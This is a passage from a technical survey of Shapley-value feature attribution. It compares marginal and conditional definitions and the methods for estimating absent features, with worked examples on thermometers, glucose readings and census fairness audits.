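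Conditional values are linear as long as the list of features stays the same. Another example, meant to disprove linearity, instead shows that the values depend on that list. It takes two models, $y^2$ and $x$, and explains a rare row where both features equal 5. When each model lists only the feature it uses, $y$ gets 22.5 from $y^2$ and nothing from $x$. For the sum of the models, with both features listed, $y$ gets 13.25 instead of 22.5. But if both features are listed for each model, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25.

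A third complaint applies to both definitions. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is independently 1 or 2, and explain the input (2, 2). If $x_1$ equals 2 in 90% of rows and $x_2$ equals 2 in 10%, the attributions are 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0.9 for $x_2$, although swapping the features leaves $f$ unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the result is right, because the attributions explain why the output differs from its average and the unusual value contributes more to that difference. Their reply seems correct for any method that uses an average as its baseline.

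Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent features with values from one chosen row, called a baseline. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies their versions of linearity, nullity and symmetry, meets the monotonicity requirement, and gives the same attributions whatever the units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. A uniqueness proof for the model $f$ is more useful to a reader than one for the set function $v$. The method can still create contradictory inputs, because combining a baseline height of 170 centimetres and 67 inches with the height of a person who is 188 centimetres tall can produce a row that lists 188 centimetres and 67 inches.

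### The case for conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland treat the independence assumption as an error to correct. Frye and colleagues go further and argue that an explanation should report conditional values, partly because two models that behave identically on real data ought to have the same explanation.

Their most persuasive example concerns discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the column for sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, so it kept most of whatever bias the original had. Yet its marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero. The network could recover most of the information it needed from the other columns. The conditional attributions were similar for both networks.

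Sundararajan and Najmi describe a fairness audit that supports the opposite conclusion. If a model obeys a rule against using a certain feature, that feature's conditional attribution can still be large, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model breaks the rule. Both arguments are sound, because whether a model uses the column for sex and whether its predictions differ by sex are separate questions. A marginal attribution of zero should not reassure an auditor who cares about whether predictions differ by sex. A large conditional attribution shows that the output is statistically related to the column, but not that the model uses the column or reconstructs it from others.

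Frye and colleagues also prove that conditional values have a simple meaning when the model is very good. If $f(x)$ equals the true probability of an outcome $y$ given all the features, then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = P(y \mid x_S)$$

which is the true probability given only the features in $S$. They checked this on survey data, using ten yes/no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional attributions of the single original forest.

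This result is the best reason to use conditional values to study data, but it also counts against using them to study a model. Any two models that reach the true probabilities get identical conditional attributions, even if one relies entirely on a column that the other ignores, so the attributions can't show which columns such a model uses.

### Being true to the model or to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. They use linear models, where the difference is easy to calculate. Take $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point (1, 1, 1), where each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The marginal attributions are the coefficients, (1, 2, 3), whatever the correlations. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are jointly normal with a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional ones are

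$$\phi = \big(1,\; 2 + \tfrac{\rho}{2},\; 3 - \tfrac{\rho}{2}\big)$$

so at a correlation of 0.8 they are (1, 2.4, 2.6). The correlated features share credit and move towards an equal split.

Chen and colleagues use a bank explaining refused loans as their example of an application that needs marginal Shapley values. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model of the log odds, to predict default on loans from a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then replaced up to ten features in each order with the average for all applicants. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. With the conditional ranking, some of the replacements went to features that the model barely used.

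This result also follows largely from the arithmetic. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the log odds change when the feature moves to its average, so no other ranking could do better. The test also assumes an applicant can change one entry while the others stay fixed. It confirms that marginal values describe edits to the model's input, but it doesn't show that applicants can make those edits.

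For the opposite case, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They trained a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

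This test is more informative because neither method is guaranteed to do better by definition, but it uses only one simulated response. Chen and colleagues also found that an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, spreads the credit itself, so a biologist can change the model and keep the simpler marginal calculation. Spreading credit finds more true genes only because correlated genes are promising candidates for further experiments, and it also gives credit to correlated genes that have no effect.

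### The objection that neither choice works

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values a catch-22. Marginal values depend on how the model handles off-distribution inputs, while conditional values require someone to decide which features to include.

They demonstrate the problem with the list by adding an exact copy of a feature, as the lung-capacity table does with height. Suppose that knowing only a patient's age raises the expected output by 2 units, knowing only the height raises it by 4, and knowing both raises it by 9. With a single height column, the conditional attributions are 3.5 for age and 5.5 for height. With two height columns, the features can arrive in six orders, and age arrives before both heights in only a third of them. The attributions become

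$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac13 \times 2 + \tfrac23 \times 5 = 4, \qquad \phi_{\text{cm}} = \phi_{\text{in}} = \tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac16 \times 7 = 2.5$$

Height now gets 5 in total instead of 5.5, although the second column added no information and the predictions are the same. Two auditors who disagree about whether to list a duplicate column would report different importance for age. Kumar and colleagues discuss one fix, which is to use only feature orderings that put causes before their effects, but the result then depends on how much the analyst knows about those causes.

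Some of their objections do not involve dependence between features. If $f$ is the product of several independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one value is a thousand times larger than another. The equal split is reasonable in one sense, because replacing any feature with its average of zero makes the product zero. But someone who expects the larger number to have the larger attribution will misread the result under either definition.

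Chen and colleagues, writing partly in reply, deny that having two definitions is a flaw in the Shapley value, since each is meaningful in its proper context. That answers the complaint about choosing between them, provided people say which they chose, but conditional values still depend on the list of features, even when they are chosen for good reasons. Yeh and colleagues have tried to avoid the choice with a third definition that takes account of both the model and how probable each input is. Their values do not satisfy all of Sundararajan and Najmi's axioms, as the impossibility in the yes/no example would suggest.

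### Spurious importance and statistical tests

Work from 2026 has reopened the question of what conditional values reveal about the world. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that they create misleading associations even with two features and a perfect model. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

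$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfasts average 60 with a standard deviation of 25, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the two are unrelated.

Consider a patient with a reading of 135 after a large breakfast of 110. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities of diabetes:

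| Known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Breakfast only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 37% |
| Both | 0.1% |

The glucose reading alone raises suspicion of diabetes, but the large breakfast fully explains it. The conditional Shapley value of breakfast is ½(15 − 15) + ½(0.1 − 37), or about −18 percentage points. If this were a fact about health, it would mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Statisticians call this effect *collider bias*. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, so once the glucose is known, evidence for one cause is evidence against the other.

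Martin and Haufe propose *causal context Shapley values*, which set the other features by hand instead of observing them. They replace each bracketed term in the Shapley formula with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid X_i,\, do(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(S)\big]$$

where $X_i$ is the feature being scored. If someone sets the glucose reading by hand, neither breakfast nor diabetes affects it, so the breakfast again reveals nothing about diabetes. Its attribution is zero.

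Zero is the right attribution for someone asking whether breakfast is related to diabetes, but it would mislead someone asking why the model rejected a diagnosis, since the breakfast entry lowered the probability from 37% to 0.1%. A marginal value would be negative too, because the model lowers its estimate when the carbohydrate entry rises. The new attributions also lose efficiency, since glucose gets about 3.5 points and breakfast gets zero, although the prediction is 15 points below the average. The method also needs a causal diagram with no hidden common causes, which researchers studying an unfamiliar disease may not have.

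Gnasso takes the opposite side and treats conditional importance as a quantity that statisticians should estimate with error bars. For each coalition he defines

$$V(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(X) - v_{\text{cond}}(S)\big)^2\Big]$$

which measures how badly the known features predict the model's output, and then divides the improvement among the features with the Shapley formula. A feature's importance is zero only if knowing it never changes the expected output, whatever else is known. In a simulation with 500 rows and five features, his 95% confidence intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of repetitions, depending on the feature. The features in that simulation were independent, so it does not test the case in which the conditional definition makes a difference.

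Gnasso says that the two definitions estimate different quantities, and that his, the conditional one, is relevant for finding which features carry information about the prediction under the real data. He does not claim that conditional values are better in general. He also cites work by Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) that provides similar inference for marginal values, so error bars are not a reason to prefer either definition. Nor does a confidence interval help an analyst who has estimated the wrong quantity for their question. In the yes/no example with $k=0$, Gnasso's definition gives each feature an importance of 0.125, and a larger sample would only make the analyst more certain that the unused feature matters.

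### Debugging, discovery and advice

Marginal values are usually the better starting point for debugging a model. A column the model does not use always gets zero, so a substantial value for a patient's record number is a sign that the model depends on it. That dependence may appear only on spliced inputs whose values contradict each other, so a programmer should check the model's outputs on those inputs before trying to fix anything. If the suspected bug is that predictions follow a sensitive attribute through other columns, conditional values are more suitable. Chen and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to check how the predictions correlate with the attribute.

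Someone using a model to learn about the world wants to know what the data contains, so the particular formula that training produced is incidental. Conditional values suit that purpose if the model is accurate and the list of features is sensible. They identify informative features, but these may not cause the outcome or even be related to it on their own, as in the breakfast example. A claim about causes requires causal assumptions or an experiment.

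Advising an affected person is harder, because a person can act on only some features and those actions have side effects. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, leaving only the ones the applicant could change. This is better than comparing the applicant with an average of everyone, but Kumar and colleagues point out that a Shapley value still averages over many coalitions. The effect of changing one feature while keeping the applicant's other values is only one term in that average.

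They also give an example with a single feature, where the marginal and conditional definitions are identical. A person's score is $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, and the average score is 0, so the attribution of $x$ is +2. That person might reasonably conclude that raising $x$ would raise the score, but 2 is already the maximum, and at $x = 2$ the score falls to 1. Running the model on the proposed change would have shown the drop. Methods for *actionable recourse* run such checks systematically, searching for changes within a person's power that would produce the desired decision.

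## Filling in the absent features

The choice between marginal and conditional values determines what $v(S)$ means, but an analyst still needs a way to compute it. Some methods run the model on unlikely inputs. Others avoid this by estimating how the features depend on one another, but errors in that estimate affect the attribution.

### One coalition under three rules

A cold store has two thermometers, A and B. After rescaling, each reading has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and together they follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. A monitoring model scores how much they disagree:

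$$f(a, b) = (a-b)^2$$

The score averages 0.4. Today A reads 2 and B reads 1, so the score is 1. In the coalition where only A is known, three removal rules fill in B as follows:

- A fixed baseline sets B to its average, 0. The coalition value is $(2-0)^2 = 4$.
- Marginal draws give B a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever A reads. The average of $(2-b)^2$ is $2^2 + 1 = 5$.
- Conditional draws give B a mean of $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ and a variance of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The average is $(2-1.6)^2 + 0.36 = 0.52$.

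The same steps for the coalition where only B is known complete the calculation. The last row of the table repeats the conditional rule with a wrong estimate of the correlation:

| Removal rule | Value with only A known | Value with only B known | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 0 | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Marginal draws | 5 | 2 | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Conditional draws, correlation 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
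| Conditional draws, correlation 0.6 | 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Thermometer B gets a negative marginal attribution because the marginal rule pairs A's reading of 2 with arbitrary readings from B. These pairs usually disagree by a large amount, and substituting today's reading from B reduces the disagreement. Real pairs of readings seldom disagree that much. The correct conditional rule uses only realistic pairs and gives both thermometers a positive attribution.

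Every conditional rule relies on a second model, which describes how the readings vary together, instead of on how $f$ extrapolates to implausible pairs. If the correlation in that model is 0.6, A's share grows from one and a half times B's to nine times B's, although $f$ is unchanged. If the second model is wrong, drawing more samples does not correct the error, because they come from the wrong distribution.

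### Fixed values and random draws

A fixed baseline needs only one model run per coalition and no statistical fitting, so the main difficulty is choosing the baseline. Column averages may describe an impossible case, such as a patient with a pregnancy value of 0.5, even though they seem neutral. They also don't reflect how much a feature varies, which is why the baseline gave 4 in the thermometer example and marginal draws gave 5.

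Marginal draws require one model run per background row for every coalition. With 100 background rows, the standard error of the value 5 in the table is about 0.42, and with 10,000 rows it is about 0.04. This sampling error is the only estimation error, since there is no conditional distribution to fit. The remaining risk is that $f$ behaves badly on the spliced rows.

SHAP software for decision trees offers a "path-dependent" option besides the marginal default. The marginal option requires a background dataset, so an analyst who has not supplied one should check which option the software used. The path-dependent option uses the tree itself. It follows the matching branch when the tree splits on a known feature, but when the feature is absent it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went down it.

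These shares contain some information about how features depend on one another, but not enough to produce conditional values. For example, suppose a tree splits only on the first of the two yes/no columns that always agree. If only the second column is known, the path-dependent rule averages the two branches and returns 0.5, although the second column's value implies that the output is 1. The attributions are (0.5, 0), the same as the marginal ones, while the conditional ones are (0.25, 0.25). On the drug-use survey data, Frye and colleagues found that path-dependent values roughly followed the marginal ones but gave more credit to the most predictive feature. They attribute this to trees' tendency to split on predictive features first.

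### Estimating the conditional distribution

Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed several ways to draw absent features given the known ones. The simplest assumes that all features are jointly normal. The analyst estimates the averages $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ once from the data. For each coalition, the absent features then have the mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

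where the subscripts pick out the rows and columns for the known features $S$ and the absent features $\bar S$. The thermometer calculation is the case with one feature of each kind. The procedure draws values from this distribution, runs the model on each completed row and averages the outputs. Fitting is cheap, but the draws can be nonsense if the features are not normal. A yes/no column might get a value of 0.3, and an income might be negative.

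A *Gaussian copula* avoids some of these problems by separating each feature's own distribution from its dependence on the others. It converts each value to its rank in the column and then to the matching point on a normal curve. It then applies the formula above and converts the draws back, so every filled-in income falls within the range of real incomes. It still assumes that a single correlation describes each pair of features over their whole range, which is false for two share prices that move together only in a crash. *Vine copulas* are more flexible because they build the joint distribution from many two-feature pieces, each with its own shape. The number of pieces grows with the square of the number of features, and Gnasso considers a straightforward fit computationally demanding beyond about a hundred features.

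Kernel methods assume no particular distribution. They take the absent values from real rows, as marginal draws do, but give more weight to rows that resemble the explained row in the known features:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f\big(x_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ falls as row $i$ gets further from $x$ on the features in $S$. A nearest-neighbour rule instead gives equal weight to a fixed number of the closest rows and none to the rest.

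The analyst must choose how quickly the weights fall with distance. If they hardly fall at all, the rule reproduces marginal draws, which would give 5 instead of 0.52 when A is known to read 2. If they fall very quickly, few rows get much weight. Among 1,000 past pairs of readings, about 11 have A within 0.1 of 2. Adding an independent feature with an equally unusual value to the coalition would reduce the expected number of matching rows to about 0.1. Kernel and neighbour rules therefore work best for small coalitions, but the Shapley formula also needs large ones.

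The strictest version of this approach counts only rows that match the known values exactly. Frye and colleagues could do this on the drug survey because many rows share the same ten yes/no answers. With continuous measurements, the only match is often the row being explained. Yeh and colleagues point out, following Sundararajan and Najmi, that every coalition with at least one feature then has the value $f(x)$, so every feature gets the same attribution. Each thermometer would get 0.3, and the attributions would still be equal if the model ignored one of the thermometers.

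### Neural networks for missing values

Frye and colleagues developed two estimators for data too complex for these methods. One is a *generative model*, which produces plausible complete rows from partial ones. It builds on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress a row into a few numbers and reconstruct the row from them. An additional network, the masked encoder, receives only the known features, with −1 marking each absent one, and learns to predict the same compressed numbers. Filling in a row then takes three steps: the masked encoder proposes a distribution over the compressed numbers $z$, the procedure draws a $z$ from it, and the decoder turns $z$ into a row. In symbols,

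$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p_\theta(x' \mid z)\; r_\psi(z \mid x_S)\; dz$$

where $r_\psi$ is the masked encoder and $p_\theta$ the decoder. The explained model $f$ then runs on many such rows, and the average is the coalition value.

Yeh and colleagues object that the decoder also generates the known features and may change their values. For a patient 188 centimetres tall, it might produce rows with heights of 186 or 190. The decoder also draws each feature independently once $z$ is fixed, so two columns that should match exactly can differ slightly. These errors are much smaller than those from splicing together two unrelated people's data, but they matter if $f$ is sensitive to small mismatches.

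The other estimator skips filling in rows and trains a *surrogate*, a network $g$ that predicts the coalition value directly. Each training step takes a real row $x$, computes $f(x)$, hides a random set of features behind the marker −1, and adjusts $g$ to bring its output for the masked row closer to $f(x)$. Since $g$ can't know the hidden values, its best strategy is to return the average of $f(x)$ over rows that share the known values, which is the conditional coalition value. The average squared error splits into two parts:

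$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - v_{\text{cond}}(S))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(v_{\text{cond}}(S) - g(X_S))^2\big]$$

Training can reduce only the second part. The first measures how much the hidden features affect the output, and no estimator can remove it.

The same error can be used to compare any two estimators of conditional values, including ones that do not come from a surrogate. On held-out data, Frye and colleagues measured:

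| Dataset | Marginal draws | Generative model | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

Subtracting the lowest possible error and taking the square root gives the typical error in a coalition value. For the drug survey, that error is about 2 percentage points of predicted probability for the surrogate, 10 for the generative model and 14 for marginal draws. The lowest possible error is unknown for the other datasets, so their figures can be used to compare the estimators but not to judge whether the better one is accurate enough.

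The surrogate also varied less between training runs and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision. But each surrogate works for only one model, so a bank that compares five credit models needs five surrogates, while a single generative model of its applicants would work for all five.

Yeh and colleagues raise a more serious objection by proving that a surrogate with the lowest possible error on its training rows would reproduce exact matching, with the equal attributions described above. A sufficiently flexible network could approach this by memorising the rows. Frye and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the network's size and learning rate on held-out data, and their low held-out errors suggest that it worked. But they could check the surrogate against the correct values only on the drug survey, the one dataset where exact matching works well, so that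 check could not have exposed the problem. The surrogate that Yeh and colleagues trained on census data had an error of 0.0136 on its training rows and 0.0278 on validation rows, a gap typical of partial memorisation.

They also showed that a low error does not guarantee a correct attribution. They started with an income model that they had deliberately biased by sex, then retrained the surrogate to hide the bias while keeping its outputs on realistic inputs nearly unchanged. Its validation error went from 0.0278 to 0.0277, but the attribution for sex fell by more than half. Two surrogates can therefore pass the same test and give different attributions, so the problem of the two yes/no columns recurs in the second model. An analyst can train several surrogates from different random starting points and compare their attributions, which would reveal accidental differences but not a flaw they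 all share.

### Confidence intervals and current software

Conditional estimates contain sampling noise as well as errors in the second model. Gnasso measures this noise in feature importance averaged over a whole dataset. His procedure divides the data into three parts, fits a Gaussian copula to two of them, and calculates each feature's contribution for every row in the third. It repeats this until every row has a result. A feature's importance is its average contribution over all rows, and the spread between rows determines the width of the confidence interval.

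The importance depends on the squared gap between $f(x)$ and the conditional coalition value, which the procedure estimates from only 20 draws. Random error in that estimate makes the squared gap too large on average. Gnasso corrects this by splitting the draws into two batches of ten, calculating a gap from each, and multiplying the two gaps. The errors in the two batches are independent, so they cancel on average.

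The intervals were reliable for independent features, but became less so as features grew more correlated. In a simulation with 500 rows, Gnasso varied the correlation between two features with coefficients 2 and 1 in a linear model and counted how often 95% intervals contained the true importance:

| Correlation | Feature with coefficient 2 | Feature with coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
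| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

At high correlations, the calculated standard errors remained too small even with more data. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group of related features, or estimating the standard error by resampling the data. Grouping seems better for columns such as the two heights, because they record the same fact and there is no need to divide credit between them.

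Another simulation used two features that were most closely related at low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula cannot represent. Coverage fell to 80% for one feature and 88% for the other. An interval based on the wrong kind of copula is centred on the features' importance under the wrong distribution, so collecting more rows narrows the interval without correcting its centre.

A significant importance score also does not necessarily mean that the model uses the feature. Gnasso tested a model that ignored one feature but used another that had a correlation of 0.8 with it. The unused feature's conditional importance was significant in all 60 repetitions, while its marginal importance was significant in 5% of them. All eight features were significant in each of two real datasets, one on concrete strength and the other on California house prices. This is unsurprising, since nearly every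 column in most real tables carries some information about the prediction.

Several packages now make conditional values practical for tables of moderate size. The shapr package (Jullum and colleagues, 2025) implements a broad range of estimators in R and Python. The xplainfi package for R (Burk and colleagues, 2026) computes marginal and conditional versions of SAGE, which uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's overall performance among its features. According to Gnasso, neither package provides confidence intervals with established coverage for conditional Shapley importance. Burk and colleagues did not present an existing type of interval as valid inference because nobody had established its coverage. Gnasso has released his own method as an R package, shapCopula.

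### Discarding or down-weighting unlikely inputs

Another approach keeps the splices from marginal draws but limits the influence of the unrealistic ones. ManifoldShap, the method of Taufiq and colleagues, discards every splice outside a chosen region $Z$ of realistic inputs. When the marginal rule supplies the draws, the coalition value is

$$v_Z(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}_Z(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]}{P\big((x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big)}$$

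where $\mathbf{1}_Z$ is 1 for an input inside the region and 0 outside. In practice, the analyst trains a classifier to recognise inputs in the region, splices rows as usual, and averages the model's output over the ones it accepts. The region could contain all inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold, or the smallest set that holds, say, 99% of the data. It could also come from a classifier trained to tell real rows from rows with some entries altered.

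For the thermometers, suppose the region contains all pairs of readings that differ by at most 1.26, as about 95% of real pairs do. When A reads 2, about 23% of the marginal draws for B fall inside the region, and their average score is 0.69. The resulting attributions, about 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, are close to the conditional ones, although the method never estimated the correlation. The method still needs a second model, but that model only has to describe the region's boundary instead of a full distribution.

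A boundary is easier to estimate, but the rule discards more draws as features become more closely related. At a correlation of 0.99, a region defined the same way would keep only about 3% of the draws. With many related features, the rule would discard almost all the splices, and the few left would determine the whole attribution.

ManifoldShap keeps linearity and a modified form of efficiency, in which the attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output inside the region. Symmetry holds if swapping the two features leaves the model, the density and the region unchanged. Taufiq and colleagues prove nullity, meaning that a feature the model ignores gets zero, when the region is a box with separate limits for each feature, but the realistic region for dependent features is usually not a box. If the monitoring model simply returned A's reading, B would still get a non-zero attribution,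 because knowing B limits which readings of A fall inside the region. In the researchers' test with a correlation of 0.85, the unused feature ranked first at 4% of the points.

They defend this by arguing that the model's output outside the region should not count. If a model that ignores a feature is modified to return zero everywhere outside the region, its output inside the region stays the same, but it now uses the feature, because the region's boundary depends on that feature. The argument is consistent, but it does little to help a programmer who wants to find unused columns.

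ManifoldShap's main advantage is that it protects against models that behave differently on splices. Taufiq and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. They built a classifier that used only race for realistic inputs and only two unrelated columns, which they made correlate with race, for all others. Among 500 held-out defendants, both marginal and conditional values ranked one of the unrelated columns first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an unrelated column first. The test favours ManifoldShap, however, because the classifier changed its behaviour at the edge of the same region that ManifoldShap used to decide which inputs to discard. An analyst who has to guess the region would probably get a less clear result, since ManifoldShap doesn't protect against changes in behaviour inside the region it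 keeps.

The joint baseline of Yeh and colleagues weights inputs by their density instead of discarding them. With $x'$ as a fixed baseline row and $p$ as the probability density of the data, the coalition value is

$$v_J(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

If a coalition's value is the model's output multiplied by the input's density $p(x)$, the output on an unrealistic splice hardly matters, because the density there is near zero. Two models whose outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon / p(x)$ at every input $x$ have coalition values that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Yeh and colleagues prove that multiplying by the density is the only rule that satisfies a set of conditions that includes this kind of robustness, linearity in both the model and the density, and versions of symmetry and nullity that apply to both. A feature is therefore guaranteed an attribution of zero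 only if neither the model nor the density depends on it.

The analyst needs to estimate the density, and can do so by training a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificial ones. On photographs from 50 ImageNet categories, training this classifier took 74 seconds, while training a surrogate took 2,976 seconds. The time saved is small in practice because each explanation took about 1,800 seconds under either rule.

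The bigger problem is that the attributions explain the product of output and density. They add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$, which few people want explained. For the thermometers, with a baseline of 0 for both, A gets −0.020 and B gets 0.042. A's reading of 2 is unusual, so it lowers the density and gets a negative attribution, although the model doesn't use the density. Adding a constant to every output can also change the ranking of the features, because the constant gets multiplied by the density.

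Taufiq and colleagues give an extreme example for a version that averages over many baselines. Their example has two independent standard normal features and the model $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density contains the factor $e^{-x_1^2/2}$, which cancels the model's output, so the product of the density and the output depends only on $x_2$. The method therefore assigns all the credit to $x_2$ and none to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses.

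On the photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by the joint baseline reduced the product of output and density faster than other rankings did, but it reduced the output itself more slowly than a ranking based on an ordinary fixed baseline. The attempt to hide a bias in the census model hardly changed the joint baseline's attribution for sex. That robustness is useful to someone who wants to know what makes an input both typical and high-scoring, but it does not make the values an explanation of $f$.

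### Training the explained model on missing features

An analyst who controls the training of the explained model can avoid a second model. In 2021, Peter Hase and colleagues proposed training the model itself on inputs with features removed. Each training step replaces a random subset of features with a marker and keeps the correct label. The coalition value is then the model's output on the masked input, so each coalition needs only one run. Jain and colleagues similarly retrained ResNet-50 on pictures with missing patches. Game-playing programs can also be trained with part of the position hidden.

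Under the usual training losses, the best possible output for a masked input is $P(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the label given only the known features. This is also the conditional coalition value of a perfect model. The surrogate above learns from the outputs of $f$, including its mistakes, while this model learns from the labels and supplies the coalition values for its own explanation.

Retraining a model with some features hidden makes incomplete inputs part of its training data, but this has drawbacks. The attribution describes the retrained model, so it can't explain a decision that a bank's existing model made last year. Learning to predict from every subset of features may also reduce the network's accuracy on complete inputs. And if training hides half of the features at a time, the outputs may still be unreliable when 90% are missing. Shapley calculations use feature subsets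 of every size, so the training masks should cover every size too.

Training on masked inputs also doesn't ensure that the model's outputs are consistent with each other. The output with B missing should equal the average output over plausible values of B, but the network learns the two separately, so they may disagree. Masked training also changes which features the model uses. Suppose a lung-capacity model uses height in centimetres but not height in inches. Retraining it with columns missing teaches it to use inches whenever centimetres are absent, so both columns will get credit. Because retraining replaces the original model, the analyst can no longer find out whether that model ignored a column.

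### Using only observed rows

The remaining methods never create a new input. Cohort Shapley, which Mase, Owen and Seiler proposed in 2019, defines $v(S)$ as the average prediction over the rows that resemble the explained row on every feature in $S$. The analyst decides what counts as similar, for instance a temperature within half a degree. Adding a feature to $S$ narrows this group, or cohort, and the feature gets credit for the change in the average. Kernel methods insert the known values into neighbouring rows, but cohort Shapley uses each row as recorded. It needs only one prediction per row, and those predictions can come from a file.

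The definition of similarity replaces the second model. If it is too loose, the cohort includes people with quite different known values, and if it is too strict, the cohort soon contains only the explained row and the method becomes exact matching, which gives features equal attributions. Like other conditional rules, the method can also credit a feature that the model ignores.

Li and Ting go further and abandon coalitions altogether. They argue that an attribution is valid only if the data distribution supports it, which rules out any spliced input. Their method, DFAX, first sorts the rows by the class that the classifier predicted for them. For each feature $s$, it then compares how common the explained row's value is in the predicted class with how common it is in all the others:

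$$I(x, s) = p^s(x \mid \text{predicted class}) - p^s(x \mid \text{other classes})$$

Both terms are densities of a single feature. The method estimates each density by placing a small smooth bump on every observed value and adding up the bumps. Li and Ting timed it against other methods on three datasets, and it was the fastest on all three, often by orders of magnitude.

DFAX is fast because it scores each feature separately, so it can't detect the effects of combinations. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is 1, and each feature is 1 in half of the rows. Each feature is then also 1 in half of the rows within each class. Because its density is the same in both classes, DFAX gives it a score of zero, even though the two features together determine the prediction. Marginal Shapley values give each feature 0.25 for the input (1, 0). DFAX also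 gives identical attributions to any two classifiers that assign the same classes to the observed rows, so it can't show which of two related columns a classifier uses.

DFAX has strong published results. Li and Ting compared it with five other methods on ten datasets. They replaced features with random values, starting with the most important, or restored features in the same order. DFAX came first or second on nine of the ten datasets. On the restoration test, where higher is better, DFAX averaged 0.77, SHAP 0.55 and a random ranking 0.58. SHAP's below-random score suggests a problem with the test or with how SHAP was run, as well as possible weaknesses in SHAP itself. The random replacements also create off-distribution inputs, which the definition of a valid attribution excludes. Li and Ting reply that this restriction applies to building an explanation, not to evaluating one, but the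 scores still depend on how each classifier responds to inputs unlike its training data.

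## What counts as a meaningful change to a board position

In board games, the pieces are natural features for perturbation-based attribution, and the rules determine which positions are possible. But a square either holds a knight or does not, so a knight cannot be blurred or set to an average value. Every change produces a different position, and changing a single piece can reverse the evaluation, as when removing a pawn worth little in itself exposes the king to checkmate.

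### Small changes and close positions

In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) argue that perturbation-based methods such as SHAP are not viable for chess because there is no obvious way to alter a position while keeping it "close" to the original. Moving even one piece usually changes the nature of the position, though the two boards may look almost identical.

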